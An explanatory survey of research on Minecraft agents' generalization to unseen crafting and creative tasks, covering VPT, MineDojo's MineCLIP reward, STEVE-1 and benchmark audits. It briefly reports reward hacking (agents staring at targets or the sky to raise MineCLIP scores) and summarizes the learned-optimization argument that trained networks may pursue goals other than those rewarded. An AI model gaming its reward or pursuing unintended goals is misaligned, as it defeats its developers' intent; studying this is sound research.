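# Generalization of Minecraft agents to unseen crafting targets and creative tasks

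## What counts as an unseen task in Minecraft

Minecraft agents are AI systems that play the video game Minecraft, either through keyboard and mouse controls or by sending commands to a program that carries them out. Researchers use them to study generalization, which is whether an agent that has learned some tasks can do others that its training left out. Minecraft suits this research because it offers thousands of possible goals, nearly all of which rely on a small set of shared steps. The shared steps also make results hard to interpret, because an agent that crafts an item for the first time may have worked out how to make it or may have made it incidentally while following its usual routine.

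Minecraft, released by Mojang Studios in 2011, is a video game set in a landscape of cubic blocks, which the game generates from a number called a seed. It has no compulsory goal. In survival mode, the usual setting for agents, the player starts with nothing, breaks blocks to gather raw materials and combines them by fixed recipes. Simple recipes fit a two-by-two grid available anywhere, while larger ones need a crafting table, a block with a three-by-three grid. A furnace smelts ore into metal. The materials a player can collect depend on their tools. Players can collect wood with bare hands, but they need a pickaxe for cobblestone, a stone pickaxe or better for iron ore, and an iron one for diamonds.

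This order, in which each tool or material becomes obtainable only after the ones before it, is the game's tech tree. Much research follows a single branch of it. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, rewarded their agent for each item on the way from the first log to a diamond pickaxe, which takes a proficient human more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. A bed is not on that branch, because it requires three blocks of wool and three planks, and no step toward a diamond pickaxe requires wool. For an agent with this training, the bed is an off-path target, meaning an item or outcome outside the sequence of steps that the agent learned to complete. The term depends on the agent's training, so a bed would not be off-path for an agent that learned to furnish houses.

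### The stone pickaxe as a graph

A stone pickaxe is an early item but already has a fair number of prerequisites. DigMinecraft's *How to make a Stone Pickaxe in Minecraft* gives the recipe as three cobblestones and two sticks on the large crafting grid. The quantities for the wooden items come from WebTribunal's *How to Make a Pickaxe in Minecraft?*.

| To obtain | The player uses up | And must have |
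|---|---|---|
| 4 planks | 1 log | |
| 4 sticks | 2 planks | |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | Crafting table |
| Cobblestone | | Wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestones, 2 sticks | Crafting table |

The two pickaxes take four sticks, which are made from two planks. The wooden pickaxe takes three more planks and the table takes four. The total is nine planks, so three logs are enough, with three planks left over.

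Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, represent such dependencies as a directed acyclic graph, in which items are points joined by arrows that never loop back. An arrow from item *u* to item *v* is labeled with the number of *u* that *v* requires. Their agent, XENON, starts at the goal and follows the arrows backward until it reaches items with no known requirements. It lists the items missing from the inventory, and a language model then chooses whether to mine, craft or smelt each one. This is means-end reasoning, which works back from a goal to the steps that would achieve it, including steps never practiced for that goal. Engineers wrote XENON's backward search by hand. Whether agents that learn from play develop anything comparable inside their networks is an open question.

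### How agents act and how they learn

An agent under low-level control sees only the screen and acts through keyboard and mouse. Baker and colleagues' agent, VPT, chooses an action 20 times a second, and collecting one log takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions even when the agent already faces the tree. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would have a 1 in 2^60 chance of doing this. An agent under API control issues program commands such as "craft this item", usually through a software library called Mineflayer. A crafting test under API control mostly measures whether the agent knows what to make and in what order. The same test under low-level control also measures whether it can drag three cobblestones into the right squares, so the two scores are not comparable.

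VPT's training used the three methods that recur in almost all later work. Behavior cloning trains a model to predict the actions that recorded players took. Online videos do not show keypresses, so Baker and colleagues first trained a separate model on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors to infer the keypresses from the images, then used it to label about 70,000 hours of video. The resulting agent made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on narrower material. After fine-tuning on recordings of contractors building basic houses, the agent made 213 times as many tables and began to craft stone tools. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts on its own, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. VPT made almost no progress this way from a random start, but when training began with a model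 that had already learned to imitate early-game play, the agent crafted an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

Reinforcement learning that started from the general video model got as far as building furnaces but stalled at smelting iron. Baker and colleagues thought that the model probably smelted too rarely for reward to reinforce the behavior, even though its training videos included players using furnaces. When reinforcement learning started from the early-game model, it got past this step. This matters for what "unseen" can mean, because reinforcement learning in this case built on behavior that imitation had already made likely enough to try.

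### Senses of "unseen"

In the weakest sense, a task is unseen if it takes place in a new world. A new seed generates hills and caves that no agent has seen, but trees, menus and recipes stay the same. New wording is about as weak a criterion, since "get a stone pickaxe" and "craft a pickaxe out of stone" require the same actions. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes its more than 800 Minecraft test tasks as "unseen tasks" because the seeds are controlled and each task has a separate instruction. Such a test can show whether an agent memorized a map, but not whether it had already practiced the task.

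Crafting a new item is a harder test, even when known skills are enough to make it. A stone shovel needs one cobblestone and two sticks, so an agent that can make a stone pickaxe already knows every step except the final arrangement on the crafting grid. How much of a task is new depends on the starting inventory. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as Minecraft Universe, has 3,452 atomic tasks, which are short tests with a single goal. Its configuration for "mine diamonds" supplies both the diamond ore and the iron pickaxe to remove the preparatory steps. A high score on these tests is good evidence of separate skills but little evidence that an agent can work out a path through the tech tree. *MCU* also joins atomic tasks into longer ones, such as mining an oak log and then crafting sticks, which tests whether the skills combine.

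A task described as unseen may be missing from reinforcement learning but present in the demonstrations. *PEAM* (2026) evaluates its agent on 11 "held-out" tasks, including crafting a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and an iron pickaxe. These are the most common steps in the game, and the label tells the reader little without saying which part of training excluded them. In *GROW*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report results on tasks they excluded from reinforcement learning, but their agent had first imitated human recordings from the VPT project. They cut those recordings into segments and labeled each one with what the player had just achieved, such as "mine iron ore". An agent trained this way may have imitated many examples of a task for which it never received a reward.

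With agents built on language models, a task can be absent from all play data but still described in text. *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gathered more than 730,000 videos, 340,000 Reddit posts and 6,735 wiki pages from the open web, including recipes for every craftable object. Google DeepMind tested its agent on Minecraft without training it on Minecraft play. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) presents this as a test of how far the underlying Gemini model's prior knowledge of the game's look and vocabulary would carry over into action. Such knowledge has gaps, at least in small models. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for the dependency graph, it missed requirements, invented items and often repeated its errors after being told that the plan had failed.

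Keeping a whole game out of training, including text about it, is harder. The SIMA Team also used ASKA, a Viking survival game that became available only in June 2024, because it was likely to be new to both Gemini and the agent. Transfer to an entirely new environment can fail. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents in one text environment and tested them in others. Most improved slightly, but the scores of seven-billion-parameter models trained on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation puzzles, fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on a simulated shopping site.

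Creative tasks are unseen in a different respect, because they provide no ready signal for training. Fan and colleagues distinguish them from programmatic tasks, whose success a program can read from the game state. Creative tasks, such as building a haunted house, have no simple success test, so evaluators need human judges or a learned scorer to decide whether the agent succeeded.

### Three explanations and what would separate them

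Suppose an agent trained to make a diamond pickaxe is asked to make a bed. If it reasons from means to ends, it should look for sheep, gather a log or so, and ignore stone. If it runs a memorized routine, a learned sequence of actions triggered by familiar situations whether or not it serves the current goal, it should chop wood, make a pickaxe and head underground. It would still appear to succeed at any target the routine happens to reach along the way. Skill recombination falls between the two. An agent that recombines skills can join practiced ones in a new order or for a new target, so it makes the bed if it has practiced hunting sheep and using the crafting grid, but gets stuck if the task requires a skill it never learned.

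| Change to the test | Means-end reasoning | Memorized routine | Skill recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed materials supplied at the start | Skips the gathering | Tends to gather anyway | Skips it if a practiced skill fits the new start |
| New goal, same scene | New steps from the outset | Old sequence continues | Practiced skills in a new order |
| Usual method blocked | Finds another, practiced or not | Repeats or stalls | Switches only to a practiced alternative |
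| Recipe altered | Revises the plan after failures | Keeps to the old recipe | Joins the wrong skills until it learns the new recipe |

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested the change in the table's top row on VPT. The agent nearly always starts by walking to the closest tree and chopping four logs. When it was given enough logs for a crafting table, it used them and carried on in most episodes, so it does usually respond to what it holds. In one episode, though, it picked up the logs in the inventory, dropped them and went to find trees, as if following a routine. It took over 500 further episodes for this to happen again. VPT also responds to the wrong things. When a brown-clothed villager was fixed in place under tree leaves, the agent punched him to death in roughly 30% of episodes, apparently mistaking him for a trunk.

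The cleanest experiments on changed goals come from robot arms. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), researchers changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and in nearly all the recorded trials the robot models still handled the original one. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that leave the familiar action valid, such as a paraphrase, from changes that require a different action. In 381 targeted trials, one model followed a behavior from training (the original task, another trained task or a hybrid) 69% of the time, followed the changed requirement at least approximately 27% of the time, and behaved incoherently 4% of the time. When the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm tracked the wrong object to its new position in all nine trials. Smooth adjustment to the surroundings is therefore weak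 evidence against a trained routine, and a better test is whether the model changes its choice of task when it should.

An agent that plans well from remembered recipes can look flexible until those recipes are wrong, so changing the rules helps separate reasoning from recall. This matters most for language models. *Mars* (2024) alters the rules of Crafter, a simplified game modeled on Minecraft, so that common sense is misleading. GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the normal rules. Giving an agent the normal rules in writing barely helped it in the altered worlds, and made it do worse where the dependencies between items had changed.

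### Why success does not reveal a search over plans

Even a clean success on an off-path target does not show whether the agent planned the steps or had stored them. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behavior alone does not establish that this search takes place. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Training can do the same for a Minecraft agent. A network that had stored a separate sequence for each item on a list, such as shovels and beds, would match a planner's score on every item.

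A task does not count as unseen just because it requires a long chain of dependent steps. VPT's memory covers 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, yet its successful runs to a diamond pickaxe last three to ten minutes. Jucys and colleagues found that the model attends mostly to the last few frames and to a handful of earlier ones, such as the pop-up that announces a stone pickaxe. They tentatively suggest that it uses these frames to identify which part of the task it has reached. If so, each stage prompts the next, and VPT does not need to hold a plan from start to finish.

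Failure is just as ambiguous, because a planner can fail when its recipe is wrong or when its controller gets stuck in deep water. Lee and colleagues therefore ran some of their tests in a text version of the game where every valid action works. Looking inside the network helps somewhat. When Chen and colleagues replaced a robot model's internal task state with one computed for a different task, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 controls. This locates where the model selects among tasks, but to show that it searches, one would have to find candidate plans inside the network and show that it compares them before it acts.

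What counts as an unseen task bears on whether training produces goal-directed systems by default, without anyone building in a planner. Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse environments push training that way. In their toy model, training has a fixed amount *P* of optimization to divide among *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Giving the network the ability to do an amount *x* of its own search uses up *f(x)* of *P*, so the total optimization applied to each situation is (*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*. Because the network can use its full search ability in every situation, more search raises this total as long as an extra unit of it uses less than *N* units of training optimization. The worry is that such a network could competently pursue, in new settings, a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues also note that local training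 methods such as gradient descent may have trouble reaching a search algorithm, and that tuned habits are more efficient when developers use far more computing power to train a model than to run it. Minecraft seems a natural place for search to emerge because it has endless worlds and thousands of goals, although *N* counts only situations that need different policies. Off-path targets therefore add more to *N* than a new seed with the same trees and recipes, which hardly adds to it.

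## MineDojo: tasks with and without a success test

MineDojo is a Minecraft simulator that comes with more than 3,000 tasks, each with a goal in plain English. Fan and colleagues released it in 2022 along with MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a gameplay clip matches a sentence. They used those scores as rewards to train agents on 12 of the tasks, then tested one agent on two tasks it had not trained on. It almost never completed either at first, but it learned both with fairly little extra training.

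### How the two kinds of task differ

Fan and colleagues define a programmatic task by five components:

- a goal in English, such as "find material and craft a gold pickaxe"
- guidance, meaning hints or a recipe for reaching the goal
- initial conditions, such as the terrain, the weather and the starting inventory
- a success function *f*<sub>S</sub>, which reads the current state of the game and returns 1 if the agent has succeeded and 0 if it has not
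- an optional reward function *f*<sub>R</sub>, which turns the same state into a number and can give credit for partial progress

A creative task has only a goal, guidance and initial conditions. Some tasks labeled creative require no creativity. Finding an ocean, for example, is labeled creative because the simulator does not provide the locations of oceans, and searching the whole world for one would take too much computing time.

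GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, wrote the guidance, and some of it is wrong. The guidance for killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, is to look for it in the Nether, an underworld dimension, but the dragon lives in a different dimension, the End. The agents in the 2022 experiments did not use the guidance, so these mistakes did not affect their scores.

MineDojo's documentation, *Benchmarking Suite*, divides the 1,581 programmatic tasks into 895 harvest tasks (obtaining materials and objects), 471 combat tasks, 213 tech-tree tasks and two survival tasks. The total overstates the variety, because templates generated the tasks by combining each target with different terrains, quantities and equipment. For example, the wool-harvesting task has versions with and without shears in the inventory, and with and without a sheep nearby. According to the documentation, an agent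 without shears must craft them, but a player can also get wool by killing the sheep. Success on the hardest version is therefore weak evidence that an agent worked out which tool it needed.

MineDojo's programmatic tasks include crafting targets that are not on the path to a diamond pickaxe. The released code lists beds, cakes, paintings and bookshelves among the items to obtain. An agent trained only to obtain a diamond pickaxe could be tested on any of them, using the success function to check the result. However, crafting in MineDojo takes a single command that names the recipe, so these tasks do not test the mouse control that crafting requires in VPT.

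The 1,560 creative tasks come from three sources. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 themselves, including "race by riding a pig". Another 1,042 came from YouTube tutorials, which annotators selected and turned into goals such as "grow cactus up to the sky". GPT-3 wrote the remaining 302 after being shown example tasks, and one of these is to build a replica of the Eiffel Tower in iron blocks.

### How MineCLIP turns video into a reward

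Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and most of these tasks had none that gave credit for partial progress. MineCLIP was meant to provide one for any goal someone could describe in a sentence. Fan and colleagues built it by further training CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, on 640,000 short clips from Minecraft videos, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time.

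MineCLIP takes the last 16 frames the agent has seen. One network turns each frame into a list of 512 numbers, and another combines the 16 lists into a single list for the whole clip. A text network turns the goal into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists for a clip and its own transcript more similar and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar, so the similarity between the clip's list and the goal's list can serve as a score. The main version of MineCLIP combines the frames with an attention network that takes their order into account, while another version averages them, which discards the order.

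To turn the score into a reward, MineCLIP compares the clip with the real goal and with several decoys. If the goal is "shear a sheep", the decoys might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". This yields a probability *P* that the clip matches the real goal. With *N* sentences in all, the reward at each step is

*r* = max(*P* − 1/*N*, 0)

With four sentences, a random guess would give the real goal a probability of 0.25. A clip with *P* = 0.7 therefore gets a reward of 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, and a clip with *P* = 0.2 gets zero. When Fan and colleagues used *P* itself as the reward, without this subtraction, success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to zero.

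This formula has a weakness with things that stay still. An agent that stands and looks at a portal keeps collecting reward without ever walking through it. For the creative tasks, Fan and colleagues therefore rewarded the change in probability from one step to the next:

*r<sub>t</sub>* = *P<sub>t</sub>* − *P*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

Without discounting, these rewards sum over an episode to the final probability minus the initial one, so the agent earns nothing extra by staring. The change-based formula did badly on the animal tasks, with a score of zero on cow hunting, so those tasks kept the original formula.

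Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) later found that staring was a problem with animals too. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, they trained new agents with the released MineCLIP. Agents succeeded at milking cows 84.1% of the time, but an agent trained specifically to hunt pigs succeeded only 1.5% of the time. Pigs run away after the first hit, so the agent has to keep chasing them, and MineCLIP's score was a poor measure of whether it was getting closer. The agent trained to hunt chickens tended to look at the sky, apparently because the sky scored well.

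Jiang and colleagues blamed this partly on poor matches between the YouTube videos and their transcripts. They cleaned the data and retrained the model to give distant targets lower scores. To do this, they sometimes treated a training clip and its correct sentence as a mismatch when the target looked small in the clip. With the new reward, agents hunted pigs successfully 30.6% of the time. Milking scores hardly changed, because the original reward was already good enough for a task that doesn't involve a chase.

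### The 12-task experiment

Fan and colleagues trained one agent for each of three groups of four tasks (animals, monsters and creative tasks). MineCLIP was the only source of reward on the creative tasks, but on the eight programmatic tasks the agents also received a reward for success. They later trained a single agent to imitate successful episodes from all 12 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each.

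| Task | Supplied at the start | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward | Single agent for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | Empty bucket | 64.5 | 62.8 | 91.5 |
| Hunt a cow | Diamond sword | 83.5 | 48.3 | 46.8 |
| Shear a sheep | Shears | 12.1 | 52.3 | 73.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | Diamond sword | 8.1 | 41.9 | 27.0 |
| Fight a spider | Sword, shield, armor | 80.5 | 87.5 | 72.1 |
| Fight a zombie | Sword, shield, armor | 47.3 | 49.8 | 27.1 |
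| Fight a zombie pigman | Sword, shield, armor | 1.6 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Fight an enderman | Sword, shield, armor | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Find a Nether portal | | 37.4 | None available | 99.1 |
| Find an ocean | | 33.4 | None available | 95.1 |
| Dig a hole | Iron shovel | 91.6 | None available | 85.8 |
| Lay carpet | Carpets | 97.6 | None available | 96.5 |

These scores are dated, because they come from a small network trained in 2022 and Google DeepMind has since tested SIMA 2 on MineDojo tasks. They are still useful for judging how much the first results on the benchmark established.

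Agents trained with MineCLIP's reward averaged 37.2% on the eight programmatic tasks, compared with 44.6% for those trained with hand-written rewards. Fan and colleagues concluded that MineCLIP's reward was competitive because a statistical test found no significant difference (*p* = 0.40), but results varied so much between training runs (the standard deviation for milking was 37 points) that a test on eight tasks could easily miss a real difference. The evidence is stronger that MineCLIP's generic reward, learned from video, was far better than a reward for final success alone. Agents trained with the final-success reward scored 47.8% on spiders, 8.8% on zombies and almost nothing on the other six tasks.

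None of the eight programmatic tasks involved crafting, and the experiment removed crafting and inventory management from the agents' controls. The remaining controls were 81 camera movements, six ways to move, and the "use" and "attack" buttons. The agents started with whatever tool the task needed, so the experiment did not test any part of the tech tree.

The creative scores are just as narrow. Two of the four tasks are to find something. The other two are digging a hole, which means attacking the ground with a shovel, and laying carpet, which means placing carpets already in the inventory on the floor of an existing house. Success rates above 90% on these last two don't show whether an agent could build even a hut, which would require it to choose a design, gather materials and put each block in the right place.

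These scores are also somewhat circular, since MineCLIP supplied both the reward and the judgment of success. Fan and colleagues checked those judgments against human labels on 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each task. The F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, was at least 97.4 out of 100, but it fell to 63.7 when they tried the same model on videos for "build a house". The check makes the judgments on portals, oceans, holes and carpets fairly credible. It does not entirely rule out that an agent trained to raise the score found views that MineCLIP overrated, as the chicken-hunting agent did with the sky.

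### Hunting pigs and harvesting spider string

Fan and colleagues then gave the agent trained on all 12 tasks two new instructions, "hunt pig" and "harvest spider string". They tested it zero-shot, with no further training on either task, and again after fine-tuning it on them with MineCLIP's reward. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on the same amount of new experience, about 5% of the total samples.

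| Success rate | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a pig | 1.3% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Harvest spider string | 1.6% | 36.5% | 12.5% |

Fan and colleagues attribute the zero-shot failure to the agent's lack of interaction with pigs and spider string during training. However, the agent had seen many pigs, because the worlds for the cow and sheep tasks contained them as distractors. An episode counted as a failure if the agent did not act on the correct animal, so it had good reason to learn to leave pigs alone. It then failed when instructed to do to a pig what it already did to a cow.

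The string task was even closer to something the agent could already do. Spiders can drop string when they die, and the agent killed spiders 72.1% of the time when told to fight them, but it succeeded at the string task only 1.6% of the time. Some of the gap may have come from spiders that dropped nothing, string left on the ground, or a different starting setup. Still, a gap this large suggests that the agent mostly failed to apply its spider-killing skill when given the new instruction.

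The fine-tuned agent has practiced hunting pigs for reward, so its 46.0% does not measure performance on an unseen task. Comparing it with the agents trained from scratch shows how much the earlier training sped up the later learning. The advantage is clear for pigs, and it fits with the 1.5% that Jiang and colleagues got when they trained on pigs alone with the same reward model. The evidence on string is weaker because both averages come from three runs, with standard deviations of 16.9 and 12.7 points.

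The agent could have adapted quickly without understanding what the new goals required. An agent that already chases animals and swings a sword will sometimes hit a pig, and further training can then reinforce the hits. VPT's reinforcement learning likewise built on skills learned through imitation. The result suggests that the agent had reusable skills but needed practice with the new target before it could apply them. It is poor evidence about means-end reasoning, because neither task needs a chain of tools or materials.

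Agents coped much better with new surroundings than with instructions that named a new animal, where they had little success. Fan and colleagues tested them on familiar tasks in 27 combinations of terrain, weather and lighting that were absent from training. Success at milking cows was essentially unchanged, at 64.8%. Hunting cows fell from 83.5% to 55.9%, fighting spiders from 80.5% to 62.1%, and fighting zombies from 47.3% to 39.9%. Agents that processed the game's images with ordinary CLIP instead of MineCLIP lost more, with milking down from 90.0% to 29.2%, though they were also trained by a different method, imitation.

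### Whether a better way to name the target helps

Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent that could already hunt only needed a clearer indication of what to hunt. They replaced the agent's written instruction with a map of the screen. GPT-4 extracts the target's name from the instruction, and a modified MineCLIP marks on the map where that target probably is. A horse that the agent has never hunted then looks much like a cow that it has, because both appear as a marked area to approach and hit. During training, the agent earned more reward as the marked area grew larger and moved closer to the center of the screen.

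After training on cows, sheep, pigs and chickens, the agent hunted those animals successfully 50.0% of the time. It succeeded 48.1% of the time on llamas, horses, spiders and mushroom cows, which it had not trained on. An episode ended as soon as any animal died, so the agent could not have reached 48.1% by attacking every animal it saw. Two otherwise identical agents that received the instruction as text succeeded 11.5% and 12.1% of the time on the same new animals.

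Part of that gap already existed on the training animals, where the agents given text averaged only about 16%. Jiang and Lu's harvest tasks give a fairer comparison because all three agents did about equally well on the trained tasks (milking, shearing, picking flowers and collecting leaves), averaging 70.4% to 75.6%. On new targets such as water and sand, the agent with the map averaged 40.8%, compared with 16.7% and 19.7% for the other two.

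Much of the 2022 failure therefore likely came from difficulty connecting an unfamiliar name to a familiar action. Making that connection is a modest form of skill recombination. "Unseen" here means that the target was left out of reinforcement learning, but MineCLIP had already learned from YouTube what llamas look like and what people call them. The test deliberately excluded new actions. The trained agents did poorly when Jiang and Lu asked them to dig a hole, partly because no single patch of dirt stands out as the target. Building a house would pose the same difficulty, since a house that does not exist yet cannot be marked on the screen.

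### The audit of the creative tasks

When Zheng and colleagues assembled Minecraft Universe, they examined MineDojo's creative tasks, which cover building and other open-ended goals, and found no usable way to run them as a benchmark. They also found repeated tasks. For example, YouTube tasks 699 and 1236 both ask for a Nether portal and differ only in whether the agent should "make" or "build" it. They considered other tasks beyond the ability of human players.

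Zheng and colleagues mark several tasks as unsolvable, including a working calculator made of redstone (the game's version of electrical wiring), a transportation system for "your city" and a life-sized replica of "your house". "Unsolvable" is too strong for some of these. They also describe the transportation system as an extreme challenge for humans, and most of the creative list comes from tutorials in which players demonstrate what they are doing. The replica task has a more basic defect, because the agent has no house to copy and a judge would have nothing to compare the result with.

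MineDojo's code for creative tasks always returns a reward of 0 and always reports that the agent has not succeeded. The function that loads a creative task supplies its goal, guidance and source, but no task-specific inventory or world, even though the formal definition includes initial conditions. A researcher can still open the task, add suitable equipment and let an agent play, but the software provides no final score and no standard starting point that would make two agents' attempts comparable.

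Zheng and colleagues fixed this by having a language model write a starting setup for each task and running the setup in the simulator to catch errors. For "decorate the cave", the player receives torches, poppies, item frames, flower pots and red dye. The researchers also removed duplicates, very complex buildings, automated redstone machines and tasks they could split into smaller ones. The resulting list is much easier to use, but it leaves out some of the most ambitious building projects, so a good score does not show that an agent could complete those.

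The audit shows a gap in measurement, which is separate from any gap in ability. MineDojo's code gives an agent that builds an excellent haunted house the same zero as an agent that stands in a field, so the score carries no information about how well either one did. Testing whether agents are worse at creative tasks requires scoring both kinds of task in the same way. Zheng and colleagues did this with a model that rates progress from video, and an agent called STEVE-1 averaged 38.4% on programmatic tasks and 22.6% on creative ones. This suggests a real difference in ability, although the creative tasks may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to creativity, such as needing more steps or more precise block placement.

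## STEVE-1 and GROOT: imitation agents on the Minecraft Universe tasks

STEVE-1 and GROOT are instruction-following Minecraft agents from 2023, trained to imitate recorded play. STEVE-1 accepts a sentence or a very short clip as its instruction, and GROOT accepts a video of someone doing the task. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested both on Minecraft Universe (MCU), along with two versions of VPT, which take no instructions. STEVE-1 and GROOT could carry out many short tasks and combine some of them when a person put the steps in order, but there is little sign that either could work out a missing step. The version of VPT tuned to obtain diamonds scored well on tasks that its usual sequence of actions happens to complete, and zero on some others.

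All four agents use low-level control. Their scores are evidence about how imitation generalizes, but they do not show what the best agents can do now, because researchers have since tested newer agents, including GROW, on MCU tasks.

### How VPT learned from video

Baker and colleagues selected VPT's 70,000 hours of training video from about 270,000 hours they found online, filtering out footage with overlays or from the wrong game mode. The model that inferred the keypresses used frames from both before and after each moment, which made the task much easier than predicting what a player will do next. For example, if the inventory screen opens in the following frame, the player has almost certainly just pressed the key for it. The model got 90.6% of keypresses right on recordings held out from its training.

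VPT then learned to predict those inferred actions from past frames alone. For a video with frames *o*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training minimizes

−Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *π*(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o<sub>t</sub>*)

where *π* is the probability that VPT gives to *a<sub>t</sub>*, the action that the player apparently took at time *t*. Nothing in this formula stands for a goal. VPT learns what players tend to do in a given situation, and a user cannot ask it for anything else.

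Of the two VPT versions tested on MCU, VPT (BC) had extra imitation training on early-game play, and VPT (RL) also had reinforcement learning afterward. The reward covered 15 items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, with 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe, but none for seeds, wool or a farming tool. During reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues penalized the agent for drifting too far from the behavior it had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it forgot later skills before it could be rewarded for them. The penalty shrank over the course of training, so skills outside the reward became less protected from being forgotten.

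### How STEVE-1 gets its goals

Baker and colleagues had tried to make VPT follow instructions by giving it the narrators' captions, but they could steer it only weakly. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) instead fine-tuned VPT to pursue goals, using about $60 of computing.

Recordings of play do not come with instructions, so Lifshitz and colleagues treated whatever the player ended up doing as the goal of the frames just before it. Their procedure starts at the beginning of a stretch of play and repeatedly jumps ahead by a random number of frames, between 15 and 200. After each jump, MineCLIP turns a 16-frame clip at that point into a list of numbers, which becomes the goal for every frame since the previous jump. If a clip shows a player breaking a log, the walk to the tree becomes a demonstration of how to reach that goal. The agent learns to predict each recorded action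 from the frames so far and the current goal.

STEVE-1's training recordings total 54 million frames, or about a month of play. Contractors produced 39 million frames while building houses or trying to get a diamond pickaxe, and VPT models produced the rest. STEVE-1 therefore never trained on a fixed list of tasks, but the recordings included plenty of digging and chopping.

A second model lets the agent follow text instructions. It takes MineCLIP's embedding of a sentence and generates an embedding that could belong to a matching clip. Lifshitz and colleagues trained it on 2,000 clips they labeled by hand, which total less than half an hour of play. They added 50,000 text-clip pairs that MineCLIP matched automatically, partly using instructions written by GPT-3.5.

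Even with a goal, the agent often ignored it and did what VPT would normally do. To counter this, Lifshitz and colleagues hid the goal 10% of the time in training, so that the same network could also predict what it would do with no instruction. When the agent plays, the network scores every possible action twice, and the final score is

(1 + *λ*) × (score with the goal) − *λ* × (score without the goal)

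Suppose the goal is to get dirt. With the goal, the network gives walking forward a score of 2 and looking down a score of 1.5. Without it, the scores are 3 and 0.5. If *λ* is 0, walking forward still has the higher score, even though the goal lowered it. If *λ* is 6, walking forward gets 7 × 2 − 6 × 3 = −4 and looking down gets 7 × 1.5 − 6 × 0.5 = 7.5, so the agent looks down.

The best values of *λ* were between about 5 and 7. With this guidance, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without it. An instruction that needed this much amplification had only a weak effect on the agent's behavior by itself, which fits the view that VPT's training had mostly produced routines.

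### What STEVE-1 could do

Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on 11 short tasks, such as chopping a tree, collecting seeds and going swimming, and two longer ones. They report that it "robustly" completed 12 of the 13. With the right text instruction, it collected 75 times as much dirt, 4.9 times as much wood and 22 times as many seeds as VPT. These figures come from only ten episodes per instruction, each lasting two and a half minutes.

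"Robustly" overstates the agent's performance on the two longer tasks, building a tower and making wooden planks. The agent almost always failed at both when it received only the final goal. It built a tower 50% of the time when prompted first to gather dirt and then to build, and it made planks 70% of the time when prompted first to gather logs and then to make planks. At least one of these two tasks must be among the 12 successes.

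These results are good evidence that STEVE-1 had learned skills that could be combined, but that it did not combine them unprompted. Making planks from nothing is about the simplest multi-step task in the tech tree, since the only missing step is to get a log, and Lifshitz and colleagues supplied that step themselves. They suspect that STEVE-1 failed to combine skills because its training goals were never more than 200 frames (ten seconds) ahead. After enough training, however, it sometimes gathered logs and built a small tower when given only the tower goal, probably because the goal clip showed a tower made of logs.

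STEVE-1 also struggled to craft more complex items, such as a boat, a bookcase or an enchanting table, and it could not build a house or obtain a diamond.

To test STEVE-1 on unseen instructions, Lifshitz and colleagues removed every sentence containing "dirt" or "dig", about 10% of the total, from the text model's training data. STEVE-1 could still follow instructions to dig holes and get dirt. This shows that the text model can handle words missing from its own training data, but the instructions were "unseen" only in a weak sense, because MineCLIP had learned those words from YouTube and the agent had trained on recordings of digging.

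STEVE-1 often generalized too broadly. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, it might punch the nearest animal of any kind. The MineDojo agent had the opposite problem. It could hunt cows but ignored pigs when told to hunt them. STEVE-1's looser matching helps only when the exact target is not nearby, because otherwise the agent may go after the wrong one.

### GROOT and video instructions

A clip of the outcome omits the steps that led to it. A picture of a finished house, for instance, does not show the order in which to place the blocks. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a video of the whole activity as the instruction. The reference videos are 128 frames long, or 6.4 seconds.

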